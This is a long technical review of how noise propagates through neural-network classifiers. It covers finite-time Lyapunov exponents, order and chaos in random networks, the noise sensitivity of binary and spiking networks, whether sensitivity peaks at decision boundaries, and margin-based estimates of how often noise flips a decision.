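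The usual remedy is QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into Q, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) describes a method by Eckmann and Ruelle that factors the first layer's derivative into Q₁R₁, multiplies Q₁ by the second layer's derivative, factors the result into Q₂R₂, and so on to the last layer. Each R measures how much the directions stretched in that layer, and each Q restores them to right angles before they all collapse onto the fastest-growing one. The i-th exponent is the average of ln|R_ii| over the layers, where R_ii is the i-th diagonal entry of R.

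Researchers developed this method for long runs and use it widely on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020), for example, averages the results from 10 input sequences, using 100 time steps for each. The decomposition can be skipped at some steps. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) sets the interval between decompositions at roughly ln κ divided by the gap between the largest and smallest exponents, where κ is the largest acceptable ratio of singular values. In the example with 16 layers, the gap is ln 10 per layer, so κ = 10⁶ requires a decomposition every six layers.

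The method can be inaccurate for a classifier with few layers, because the averages of ln|R_ii| approach the exponents only after many steps. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) advises discarding an initial stretch of the run while the directions settle. A recurrent network can run for longer to allow for this, but a 16-layer classifier has too few layers to discard any. For example, a layer that adds the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged has a matrix that already has zeros below the diagonal and ones on it, so the method gives two exponents of 0 however often the layer repeats. After 16 such layers, the true singular values are about 16 and 1/16, so the FTLEs are +0.174 and −0.174. After 1,600 layers, the FTLEs are within 0.005 of zero, and the method is nearly right.

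The error disappears if the calculation starts from the directions that J turns into the axes of the ellipsoid, instead of from the identity. Power iteration on many vectors at once can find these directions. It carries the vectors forward through the layers and back through the transposed layers several times, with a QR decomposition after each step.

### The worst direction and a random one

The largest FTLE measures growth in the direction an adversary would look for. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its growth depends on all the singular values.

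The matrix J stretches d perpendicular input directions by the factors s₁, …, s_d. A random vector u of length 1 has a component in each of these directions, and since the squares of the d components add up to 1 and no direction is special, each square averages 1/d. The squared length of Ju therefore averages (s₁² + … + s_d²)/d. The average growth is the square root of this:

average growth = √(Σ s_i² / d).

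Suppose a 16-layer network for images of 784 pixels has a Jacobian with one singular value of 10 and 783 of 0.1. The mean of their squares is (100 + 7.83)/784 = 0.1375, and its square root is 0.37. A random disturbance thus shrinks to about a third of its length, a rate of (1/16) ln 0.37, or −0.062 per layer, even though the largest FTLE is +0.144, which indicates amplification.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 2.8 in this space and moves the final state by a root-mean-square distance of 1.04. An adversarial perturbation of the same length along the top singular direction would move the state by 28, if the linear approximation held that far. The ratio is 27, close to the maximum of √d = √784 = 28, which occurs when the network responds to only one direction. The same factor of √d separates random from adversarial perturbations near a flat boundary, but here the ratio depends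 on the singular values.

Even the average growth depends mostly on the one sensitive direction, which accounts for 93% of the sum of the squared singular values. A few draws that point along this direction raise the average, so the typical draw shrinks more than the average indicates, to about 0.26 of its length. About one draw in 190 doesn't shrink at all. A tester can estimate the average by drawing random vectors, computing a Jacobian-vector product for each and averaging the squared lengths. Because one direction dominates, this takes about 170 draws to reach a standard error of 10% in this network, whereas one draw would be enough if all the singular values were equal.

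How often noise changes a decision depends on the score margin as well as on growth, so a network with large growth and a large margin can be as robust as one with small growth and a small margin. For two classes, let m be the margin and s the length of its derivative with respect to the input. Noise then changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation σs, and the flip rate is about Φ(−m/(σs)). In the earlier example with two coordinates, m = 15 and s = 5, so with σ = 1 the formula gives Φ(−3), or 0.13%, as before.

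All these quantities describe infinitesimal disturbances, and real noise may be too large for the approximation. For example, a neuron that computes tanh(10x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0, so the linear approximation predicts that a disturbance of 0.5 will change its output by 5, but the output can't exceed 1. Comparing the Jacobian's prediction with the measured gap between the network's responses to a clean input and a noisy copy shows whether the approximation holds for that noise.

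### Order and chaos in random networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, and for very wide networks with such weights, a theory predicts the average growth without computing any Jacobian. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer, and each neuron's constant term, or bias, from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². When a layer has many neurons, the random differences between them average out, so a few numbers describe the state well. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory.

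The theory follows two inputs through the layers. It tracks q, the average squared input to a neuron, and c, the correlation between the two states, which is 1 when they are identical. In tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, q often settles to a constant value within about four layers. The correlation takes around 20. Once q has settled, the squared distance between the two states is proportional to 1 − c, and when c is close to 1, each layer multiplies 1 − c by

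χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′²),

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function at a typical neuron. Poole and colleagues show that χ is also the average squared growth of a small random disturbance in one layer. Over L layers the average growth is therefore about χ^(L/2).

The earlier examples of a gap that shrinks or grows by 10% at every layer correspond to χ = 0.81 and χ = 1.21. Neighbouring inputs converge when χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and move apart when it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). Small weights and strong biases favour order, because every input receives the same biases. Poole and colleagues use the term "transient chaos" because the network has a fixed number of layers.

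Both phases are bad for a deep classifier. In the ordered phase, all inputs eventually reach the same state, so the network can't distinguish them. In the chaotic phase, the correlation between any two different inputs approaches the same value below 1, so after enough layers, two noisy copies of one photograph are as far apart as two unrelated photographs.

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers this takes. In the ordered phase, the correlation approaches its final value with a depth scale of −1/ln χ layers, the depth over which the remaining difference falls to 37% of its initial value. The scale is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. χ also affects training. In layers of equal width, the average squared gradient is multiplied by χ at each layer as it passes backward, so gradients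 vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks could learn only when their depth wasn't much greater than the depth scale.

They also show the effect of dropout, which adds random noise inside the network by switching off random neurons during training. Two copies of one image that pass through different random selections of neurons no longer stay identical, however small the share switched off. Perfect correlation is then no longer a resting point, so the sharp border between order and chaos disappears and the depth scale stays finite for all weights.

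χ is a limited guide to a trained classifier because it is an average over random weights and random directions. It misses the worst direction even in the simplest case. In a very wide linear network with 16 random layers and χ = 1, the average growth is exactly 1, but the largest singular value is about 6.7 according to random matrix theory, which corresponds to an FTLE of +0.119.

Training also changes the weights. Storm and colleagues trained networks with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons from three starting points, where the theory predicted shrinkage, no change and growth respectively. In all three cases, the distribution of the largest FTLE across inputs moved until its centre was near zero. The starting value of χ affects whether a network can learn, but it is a poor guide to how the trained network will respond to noise. The exponents also vary between inputs at finite width, so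 some images can have large positive exponents even when the average is zero.

### Noise in networks of bits

Derivatives can't usefully measure stability in networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1, because the slope of such a neuron is zero almost everywhere and infinite at its threshold. For these networks, mathematicians use noise sensitivity, a concept from the study of functions that take n bits and return one. Noise sensitivity is the rate at which the output flips, averaged over all possible inputs, when each input bit is flipped independently with probability ε.

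A majority vote returns the more common of two values. If the input is 10,001 random bits, each −1 or 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100. When each bit flips with probability ε = 1%, about 100 bits flip. Some flips raise the sum and others lower it, so it typically changes by only about 20, and the result changes only if the vote was close. As the number of bits grows, the original and noisy sums, suitably scaled, approach a pair of normal variables with correlation 1 − 2ε. These have opposite signs with probability arccos(1 − 2ε)/π, which is 6.4% for ε = 1%.

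Parity returns 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Each flip changes the parity, so the noisy result differs from the original whenever the number of flips is odd. This happens with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)/2, which is 43% for 100 bits and ε = 1%. With 1,000 bits it is practically 50%, so the noisy result predicts the original no better than a coin toss.

*Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) examines whether random networks are noise stable or noise sensitive. Both terms have standard definitions for a family of functions whose number of input bits, n, grows. The family is noise stable if a small enough noise level ε brings the flip rate below any chosen positive threshold for all n at once. It is noise sensitive if, for every fixed ε above zero, the covariance between the outputs on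 the original and noisy inputs goes to zero as n grows. Majority is noise stable, and parity is noise sensitive. A constant function satisfies both definitions because its output never changes and the covariance is therefore zero, so noise sensitivity implies frequent flips only for functions that return both values often.

Their basic network has n neurons in every layer, independent Gaussian weights, no biases, and the sign function as its activation. If a share v of the bits differs between two states, each neuron in the next layer differs with probability

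g(v) = (2/π) arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

For v = 1% this is again 6.4%, since each neuron takes a weighted majority vote. The next layer starts from 6.4% and not from 1%, however, so the differences build up. In a very wide network the shares are:

| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that differ | 1% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 26.4% | 34.4% | 39.9% |

After ten layers the share is about 49%. For small v, g(v) is close to 0.64√v, so smaller disturbances grow by a larger factor. A change in 1% of the bits grows 6.4-fold in one layer, and a change in 0.01% grows 64-fold. In mean-field terms, χ is infinite and the network is always in the chaotic phase.

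Jonasson and colleagues prove that a network's noise stability depends on its depth. If the number of layers stays bounded as the width grows, and the function that reads the last layer is itself stable, the network is noise stable. If the number of layers grows without limit, however slowly, the randomly drawn network is noise sensitive with high probability. The sensitivity result extends beyond random bits to realistic input distributions, such as images of handwritten digits, as long as the noise nearly always changes at least one bit but not all of them.

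Deep networks become stable again when the weights into different neurons are correlated and the correlation approaches 1 fast enough as the width grows. Jonasson and colleagues also study a simple convolutional network, in which each neuron takes the majority of a small window of neurons in the layer below. The network is stable if the window moves by one position from each neuron to the next, and sensitive if it moves by two or more. The simplest sensitive case has windows of three neurons that don't overlap. A flipped input changes the majority only when the other two inputs disagree, which happens half the time, so each layer multiplies a small flip rate by 3 × ½ = 1.5.

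### Spiking networks

Spiking networks run over T time steps. Each neuron keeps a running total of its weighted inputs, called its potential. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse and subtracts the threshold from its potential. The network picks the class whose output neuron emits the most pulses.

Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, study spiking networks with random weights and no leakage of the potential over time. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and time steps, a sufficiently wide network's decision stays the same with high probability when up to about √n of its n input bits change. This is consistent with the result that deep random networks are sensitive, since the depth here stays fixed while the width grows.

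"Sufficiently wide" is a demanding condition, though. For two classes and L layers, the main term of the bound on the flip rate contains the share of flipped bits raised to the power 1/2^(2L+1). With 1% of bits flipped, this factor is 0.56 for one layer and 0.998 for five. Further terms multiply it, and one of them is about 18 at a width of 1,000. A bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for networks of that size.

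The ordinary sign network itself approaches stability slowly, so the slow rate isn't only a weakness of the proof. At a width of n = 100 million, flipping √n bits changes only 0.01% of the input, yet about 14% of the neurons differ after three layers.

Araya and colleagues therefore also measured flip rates directly, in networks with up to 10,000 inputs. In five-layer networks, depth appeared to affect the flip rate more than the number of time steps did, but its effect was smaller than the bound implied. They then trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and disturbed each test image 100 times, flipping on average up to 28 of a digit's 784 components or 55 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072. On the digits, training made decisions considerably more stable than those of random networks. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the network had learned its task less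 well.

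## Are classifiers most sensitive at their decision boundaries?

Classifiers are often most sensitive to small input changes near their decision boundaries, where their answers change. Kondo, Sunada and Niiyama (2021) reported this pattern in trained networks in *Lyapunov exponent analysis for multilayer neural networks*. But sensitivity at a boundary can also be the same as elsewhere, or even lower, depending on how the network was trained and on the layer at which sensitivity is measured. A tester therefore cannot always find the boundaries by mapping the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE), the growth rate of the fastest-growing disturbance.

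### Ridges in a two-dimensional task

Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks of different depths and widths to classify points in the plane. A circle separates the two classes, which have target outputs of +1 and −1. The dataset has 40,000 points, 90% of them for training. Training minimized the squared difference between output and target, and every network classified at least 98% of points correctly. The researchers then computed the largest FTLE from the input to the last hidden layer at points across the plane.

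In narrow, deep networks, the map has a ridge of large positive exponents along the circle. Perturbations on the ridge grow fastest in the direction straight across it, so a small step over the boundary changes the hidden state far more than an equal step along it. Fluid dynamics researchers use similar ridges, called Lagrangian coherent structures, to divide a flow into regions. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* reports that ridges coincide with decision boundaries in neural ODEs too.

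Extra layers make the ridge stand out more in total growth, which is the FTLE multiplied by the number of layers L. As L increases, total growth levels off on the ridge but continues to fall elsewhere. It levels off because the task requires the output to change by roughly 1 between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the circle. If those points are 0.01 apart, the network must stretch the gap about a hundredfold, so total growth is about ln 100 = 4.6 at any depth. The FTLE would then be 0.58 with 8 layers and 0.29 with 16, although both networks stretch the gap equally.

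### Why the ridges fade in wide networks

More neurons per layer have the opposite effect. Storm and colleagues found that at the centre of the plane, far from the circle, total growth in deep networks roughly follows −cL + ln N, where N is the number of neurons per layer and c is a constant. Widening the network therefore raises this background growth, and the ridge disappears when the background reaches K, the total growth on the ridge. This happens at a width of about e^(K + cL), so each additional layer multiplies the required width by e^c. If c were 0.5, ten more layers would multiply it by about 150. The researchers caution that the exact law may depend on the details of training.

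Wide networks still classify well without a ridge, possibly because their many random hidden neurons spread the inputs through a space with so many dimensions that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Only the output weights would then need training. To test this, Storm and colleagues left the hidden weights of a two-layer network at their random starting values and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the network became wider, although a fully trained network was still more accurate.

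They suggest that wider networks may resist adversarial attacks better because the ridges fade. They did not test this, and a flatter map of sensitivity doesn't by itself move the boundary further from the inputs.

### From a circle to images

For handwritten digits, Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons, which reached 98.88% accuracy. The input space has 784 dimensions, so they could not draw the ridges directly. Instead, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output, retrained only that layer and the output, and used the two neurons' values as coordinates on a map. The digits form ten clusters on this map. The largest FTLE is very small or negative at the cluster centres and clearly positive around them.

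The evidence that these high values mark decision boundaries is indirect. Test images with a higher FTLE were misclassified more often, and predictions for them were more uncertain. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained an ensemble of ten networks from different random weights, averaged their output probabilities and computed the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 0 when the averaged output puts all the probability on one digit and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. They also followed an adversarial attack that gradually turned a 9 into a 4. The FTLE was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. Results for CIFAR-10 led to similar conclusions.

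This comparison includes only errors on clean images. Ambiguous digits are hard to classify and tend to lie near a boundary, so the correlation could arise without any noise. A high FTLE is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how often noise would change that answer.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, used a different measure and found a similar pattern in larger networks. They calculated how much the mapping from the input to a hidden layer magnifies a tiny area or volume of input space. This factor is the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, whereas the largest FTLE depends only on the largest one. In a 34-layer residual network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, magnification was greatest near the boundaries, especially where several met, and the contrast was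 stronger in later layers. Magnification was also high near boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place, so a peak marks the network's own boundary, which may differ from the true one.

These results come from lines and planes through a space of 3,072 dimensions. The images along them are blends of two or three photographs, unlike anything a camera would record. The pattern also varied between two methods that train a network without labels. It appeared with Barlow Twins but wasn't clear with SimCLR.

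The two studies seem to disagree about width. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues still found a clear peak with 250 neurons in a single hidden layer, on a task with a wavy boundary in the plane. However, there is no fixed width at which the ridges should disappear. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also prove that in an infinitely wide layer with random weights, magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so it is unrelated to the boundary unless the task also depends only on that distance.

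### A case that can be solved exactly

These observations don't establish when a ridge has to exist. Panahi and colleagues answer this for classes whose distributions are known. Suppose two classes are equally common and the inputs in each form a Gaussian cloud around the class's mean, with the same standard deviation τ in every direction. If the means are a distance D apart, the best possible boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Let r be an input's signed distance from this surface, positive on the side of class 1 and negative on the side of class 0.

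The density of a Gaussian cloud at distance q from its mean is proportional to exp(−q²/2τ²). The squared distances from an input to the two means differ by

(r + D/2)² − (r − D/2)² = 2Dr,

because any movement parallel to the boundary changes both squared distances equally. The density of class 1 is therefore e^(αr) times that of class 0, where α = D/τ², and the probability that the input belongs to class 1 is

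p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)).

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability a network assigns to the true class. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it gives exactly this p. Its slope is

dp/dr = αp(1 − p) = (α/4) sech²(αr/2),

where sech z = 2/(e^z + e^(−z)) equals 1 at z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. Since only movement across the boundary changes p, this slope is also the largest singular value of the Jacobian. The sensitivity of the probability therefore has its maximum exactly at the boundary, and the most sensitive direction points straight across it.

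If the means are 2 apart and τ = 1, then α = 2. The sensitivity is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.21 at a distance of 1 and 0.035 at a distance of 2. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 points from a case with the same peak sensitivity. Its accuracy was 83.67%, compared with 83.69% for the best possible rule on the same test points. Its average sensitivity at the boundary was 0.507.

### The same boundary with and without a ridge

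Most classifiers calculate p from a score called the logit. In the two-class example, the logit that minimizes cross-entropy is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals αr. Its slope is α everywhere, so it has no ridge. The ridge in the probability comes entirely from converting the logit into p.

Training with squared error gives a different logit. If the targets are +1 and −1, the best output at each point is the average target, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 = tanh(αr/2). Its slope, (α/2) sech²(αr/2), is largest at r = 0, so the score itself now has a ridge there. The table compares the three outputs for α = 2.

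| Output | Sensitivity at r = 0 | at r = 1 | at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| Logit, squared error | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.071 |
| Logit, cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three outputs give the same decision for every input, so their flip rates are identical even though their sensitivities differ. For an input at r = 1, the flip rate is 2.3% when σ = 0.5.

Ridges can also cause errors in flip rates estimated from the Jacobian. Dividing the logit by its slope gives the linearized distance to the boundary, which equals the true distance if the slope is constant between the input and the boundary. At r = 1, the cross-entropy logit gives 2/2 = 1, which is correct. The squared-error logit gives 0.76/0.42 = 1.81, which is too large because the slope is lower at the input than nearer the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the linear estimate of the flip rate is then 0.014%,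 about 1/160 of the true rate.

Storm and colleagues used squared error for their circle task, so this calculation would suggest a ridge at the output. It doesn't fully explain their maps, since they measured the last hidden layer and their classes were not overlapping Gaussian clouds. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a logit with constant sensitivity in practice either. The ideal logit αr grows without limit, but a tanh network's hidden state is bounded, so its logit must level off somewhere.

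### When the peak lies beside the boundary

The exact result also requires the two clouds to be equally wide. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) uses the categorical Fisher information to measure how quickly the class probabilities change. For two classes and one input coordinate, this information is the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). When the clouds differ in width, its peak moves off the boundary towards the wider class.

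In one example, a narrow class has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and a wide class has mean +1 and standard deviation 2. The boundary between the means is at 0.24, but the categorical Fisher information peaks at about 0.81. The slope of p peaks at about 0.58, where it is 10% steeper than at the boundary. The slope of the ideal cross-entropy logit increases towards the wide class, with no peak in this region. The shift is small when both classes are narrower. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at −0.09 and the categorical Fisher information peaks at about 0.005.

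Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also explain why training should stretch the space near boundaries. If the neurons themselves are slightly noisy, the network loses information about the class, and it loses most where the class probabilities change quickly. Stretching those regions moves the hidden states further apart, so noise of a given size is less likely to confuse them. To test this, they trained a network with noisy neurons on handwritten digits and measured its sensitivity along 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. After training, the last hidden layer was most sensitive where the answer changed.

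This benefit applies only to noise that enters after the stretching. Noise in the input is stretched along with the difference between the classes, so the ratio of that difference to the noise stays the same. A ridge can therefore protect a network from noise in its own neurons but not from noise in a photograph.

### A boundary where sensitivity is lowest

With three classes, the probabilities can be less sensitive at a boundary than on either side of it. Panahi and colleagues place the means of classes A, B and C at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side D, again with equally common classes and equally wide clouds. On the boundary between A and B, both classes have the same probability a, and C has the remaining 1 − 2a. The value of a is 1/3 at the centre of the triangle, where all three boundaries meet, and rises towards 1/2 along the boundary away from C.

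The largest singular value of the Jacobian is now D/(√2 τ²) times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of the three probabilities. This matrix describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the scores. On the boundary between A and B, its largest eigenvalue is a, and the most sensitive direction still points straight across. If an input moves a short distance x straight across the boundary, the eigenvalue becomes approximately

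a + (a/2)ψt², with t = Dx/(2τ²) and ψ = −(6a² + 3a − 2)/(3a − 1).

The boundary is a local minimum of sensitivity if ψ is positive and a local maximum if ψ is negative. ψ changes sign at a = (√57 − 3)/12, or about 0.379. Moving to t = 0.3 raises the eigenvalue from 0.35 to about 0.375 when a = 0.35, but lowers it from 0.40 to about 0.386 when a = 0.40.

A rough explanation is that a class's probability responds most strongly to its score when that probability is near one half. Near the centre of the triangle, A has a probability of only a little over one third on the boundary between A and B, because C still has substantial probability. A step towards A brings its probability closer to one half, so the sensitivity rises. Far from C, where C has little probability, A and B are both near one half on the boundary itself.

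The minimum occupies only a small part of the boundary. With D = 2 and τ = 1, it extends about 0.26 from the centre of the triangle, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of each class. For ten classes with all means equally far apart, the corresponding formula gives a = 0.30 for the change if the other eight classes are equally probable. The effect therefore concerns inputs for which several classes, rather than only two, have appreciable probability.

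To check the prediction, Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden neurons on 21,000 points from three such classes. The network's sensitivity had a minimum at the boundary for a = 0.35 and a maximum there for a = 0.40. Across the plane, its largest FTLE had a correlation of 0.995 with the exact values.

This result and the finding of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues that magnification is greatest where several boundaries meet can both be true, because magnification measures the change in area, whereas the FTLE measures stretching in the most stretched direction. In the three-class model, the area magnification is proportional to the product of two eigenvalues, which equals three times the product of the three class probabilities. The magnification is largest at the centre, where both eigenvalues are 1/3. Far out along a boundary, one eigenvalue approaches 1/2 and the other approaches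 0, so the network stretches one direction more but barely magnifies area. The FTLE is therefore lower at the centre than anywhere else on the boundary.

### Growth that the final layer ignores

The hidden layers can have a ridge that has nothing to do with the decision. Panahi and colleagues construct an example in which the input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the decision depends only on whether x₁ is positive. The last hidden layer has two neurons, with values

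h₁ = tanh(x₁) and h₂ = tanh(2(x₁ − 1)).

The final layer uses h₁ as its logit and ignores h₂, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 0.

The slope of h₁ is sech²(x₁), which is 1 at the boundary and 0.42 at x₁ = 1. The slope of h₂ is 2 sech²(2(x₁ − 1)), which is 0.14 at the boundary and 2 at x₁ = 1. The largest singular value for the whole hidden state is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, which is √(1² + 0.14²) = 1.01 at the boundary and √(0.42² + 2²) = 2.04 at x₁ = 1. A map of the hidden layer's FTLE would therefore show a ridge near x₁ = 1, where no decision changes, and nothing remarkable at the boundary.

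Input noise strongly disturbs h₂ near x₁ = 1, but this cannot change the decision because the final layer gives h₂ a weight of 0. If an error changed that weight to 0.1, the slope of the logit at x₁ = 1 would rise from 0.42 to 0.62. Noise growth that the final layer removes is therefore harmless with the correct weights but a possible weakness in devices that store their weights imprecisely.

Panahi and colleagues separate the two kinds of growth by projecting the change in the hidden state onto the direction that the final layer uses. Only this projection, the visible part, affects the logit. A ridge in the visible part is also a ridge in the whole hidden layer if, at every input away from the boundary, total growth is lower than visible growth at the nearest boundary point. The example violates this condition because total growth away from the boundary is 2.04, while visible growth at the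 nearest boundary point is 1.

### Training a network to have a ridge

Panahi and colleagues then tried to create the ridge by further training, or fine-tuning. Their test used the two-moons dataset, in which two crescents of points in the plane curve around each other. They trained a network with four hidden layers of four neurons for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) using cross-entropy. They then trained two copies for another 1,000 epochs, one in the same way and the other with three added penalties:

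- Visible growth has to decline with distance from the boundary.
- Growth that the final layer ignores has to stay small compared with visible growth.
- The logits have to stay close to those of the original network, so that the boundary moves as little as possible.

The penalty on visible growth was zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so the changes must have come from the other two.

For each of 4,813 test points, the researchers compared total growth in the hidden layers at that point and at the nearest point on the boundary. In the copy with ordinary training, 924 test points (19.2%) had more growth than their nearest boundary point. In the copy with the penalties, only 6 did. Fine-tuning with the penalties therefore produced an almost perfect ridge of growth along the boundary. Accuracy was 96.94% with ordinary training and 96.96% with the penalties, a difference of one test example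 out of 5,000.

They also prove that small enough penalties guarantee a ridge, provided the limits hold at every input near the boundary. With the worst values among the sampled points, the formula would limit total growth at a distance of 1 from the boundary to 91% of its value on the boundary, but a sample can't show that the limits hold between those points. The proof also requires the hidden layer to respond only in the direction that the final layer reads when the input is on the boundary itself. This requirement is natural for two classes, but a classifier with many classes needs its hidden layer to respond in several directions.

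The median linearized distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 with ordinary training to 2.18 with the penalties. Panahi and colleagues describe this increase as improved robustness, but it is weak evidence of that. The linearized distance increases when the slope becomes lower at the inputs and steeper near the boundary, even if the boundary stays in place, as happened with the squared-error logit. The fine-tuning encouraged this change in slope, and one of its penalties discouraged the boundary from moving.

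The shape of the data is another reason for doubt. On the dataset's usual scale, each moon is a half-circle of radius 1, and before random scatter is added, every point on one moon lies within about 1.06 of the other. A straight line between points with different decisions must cross the decision boundary, so the median true distance to the boundary could not be close to 2.18. On that scale, even the value of 0.95 before fine-tuning would be too high.

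All the experiments by Panahi and colleagues use inputs with two coordinates, where the √d gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations is much smaller than in images. Neither they nor Storm and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and measured the accuracy or the flip rate. Such a test would be easy to run on the two-moons networks and would show whether the fine-tuned copy keeps its decisions more often under noise.

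## Do stability measures predict accuracy under noise?

For a single image and weak noise, a classifier's sensitivity and score margin together predict how often the decision will change. Sensitivity alone can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Several studies have compared whole networks by sensitivity alone and checked the results against accuracy on clean or attacked images, which can differ greatly from accuracy under random noise.

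### The margin and its slope

Let m be the margin between the winning class and its only rival, and let ∇m be its gradient, the vector of its derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. As before, Gaussian noise changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of about σ‖∇m‖, so

flip rate ≈ Φ(−m/(σ‖∇m‖)).

The formula is exact if the margin is a linear function of the input.

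Suppose that, at the same image, classifier A has a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 20, while classifier B has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 5. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a flipped decision in about 3 of every 10 million draws for A and about 230,000 of every 10 million for B. A's decision is far more stable even though A is four times as sensitive, because its margin is ten times as large.

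The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) λ limits the gradient of the margin m, the difference between two scores. Over L layers, a small change in the input moves the scores by at most e^(λL) times its size, and the margin by at most √2 times that. A 16-layer network with λ = +0.144 stretches a disturbance at most tenfold, so ‖∇m‖ is at most 14.1. With a margin of 5 and σ = 0.1, the predicted flip rate is at most 0.02%. The actual rate may be much lower, because the most stretched direction may raise both scores together and leave the margin unchanged.

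Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the predicted flip rate unchanged, because m and ‖∇m‖ grow by the same factor. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the hidden state between them ten times as sensitive but leaves every score unchanged. Therefore, no measure of hidden sensitivity can determine the flip rate by itself.

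Sensitivity predicts accuracy under noise better when margins are similar. For example, training with squared error on targets of +1 and −1 pulls the output towards those values, so well-classified inputs have similar margins. Among these inputs, noise should change the predicted class less often for those with smaller gradients. Cross-entropy has no such target value, so two networks trained with it can have very different margins.

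### Testing the prediction one image at a time

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extended the prediction to many classes and compared it with measured flip rates. The decision stays the same only if the predicted class still scores higher than every other class. The score difference for each other class has its own ratio of margin to gradient. If these differences are linear in the input, noise shifts them by jointly normal amounts, and the correlation between any two shifts is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The chance that all the differences stay positive is then a multivariate normal probability.

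The angles between boundaries can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of 100 perpendicular boundaries, about 10% of noise draws left the decision unchanged, but 97.7% would if all the boundaries coincided. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries of real networks were far from perpendicular, so multiplying the separate survival probabilities would not be justified.

Han and colleagues tested two ways of finding the margins and gradients. The Taylor estimator takes them from the clean image. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages them over several noisy copies, which fits a straight line to the scores across the region that the noise reaches. They compared both estimators with the share of 10,000 noisy copies for which the classifier's decision stayed the same, using handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

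On an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, and the Taylor estimator was nearly as accurate. Both became less accurate as σ increased, but they remained accurate up to higher noise levels in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients. Han and colleagues attribute this to those networks being closer to linear around each image.

The estimators are also much faster than sampling. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, sampling with 10,000 draws per image took 19 minutes and 56 seconds on a GPU, while the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and the MMSE estimator took 6 seconds. These times imply speed-ups of about 600x and 200x, although the paper's text gives 35x and 17x.

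The MMSE time comes from five noisy copies per image, while the accuracy tests used 500. Five are too few for a reliable estimate on one image. Even for a linear classifier, averaging the margin over N independent copies leaves an error in m/(σ‖∇m‖) with a standard deviation of 1/√N, or 0.45 for five copies. If the true ratio is 2, the true flip rate is 2.3%, but an error of one standard deviation changes the estimate to 0.7% or 6%, depending on its direction. The Taylor estimator gives the exact answer for a linear classifier without any noisy copies.

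Han and colleagues also tested whether a network's confidence, the probability that the softmax function calculates from the scores, could replace these calculations. It was the least accurate estimator, because it doesn't depend on σ and rescaling the scores changes it. With two classes, a margin of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and multiplying the scores by ten raises it to 99.995% without moving the boundary.

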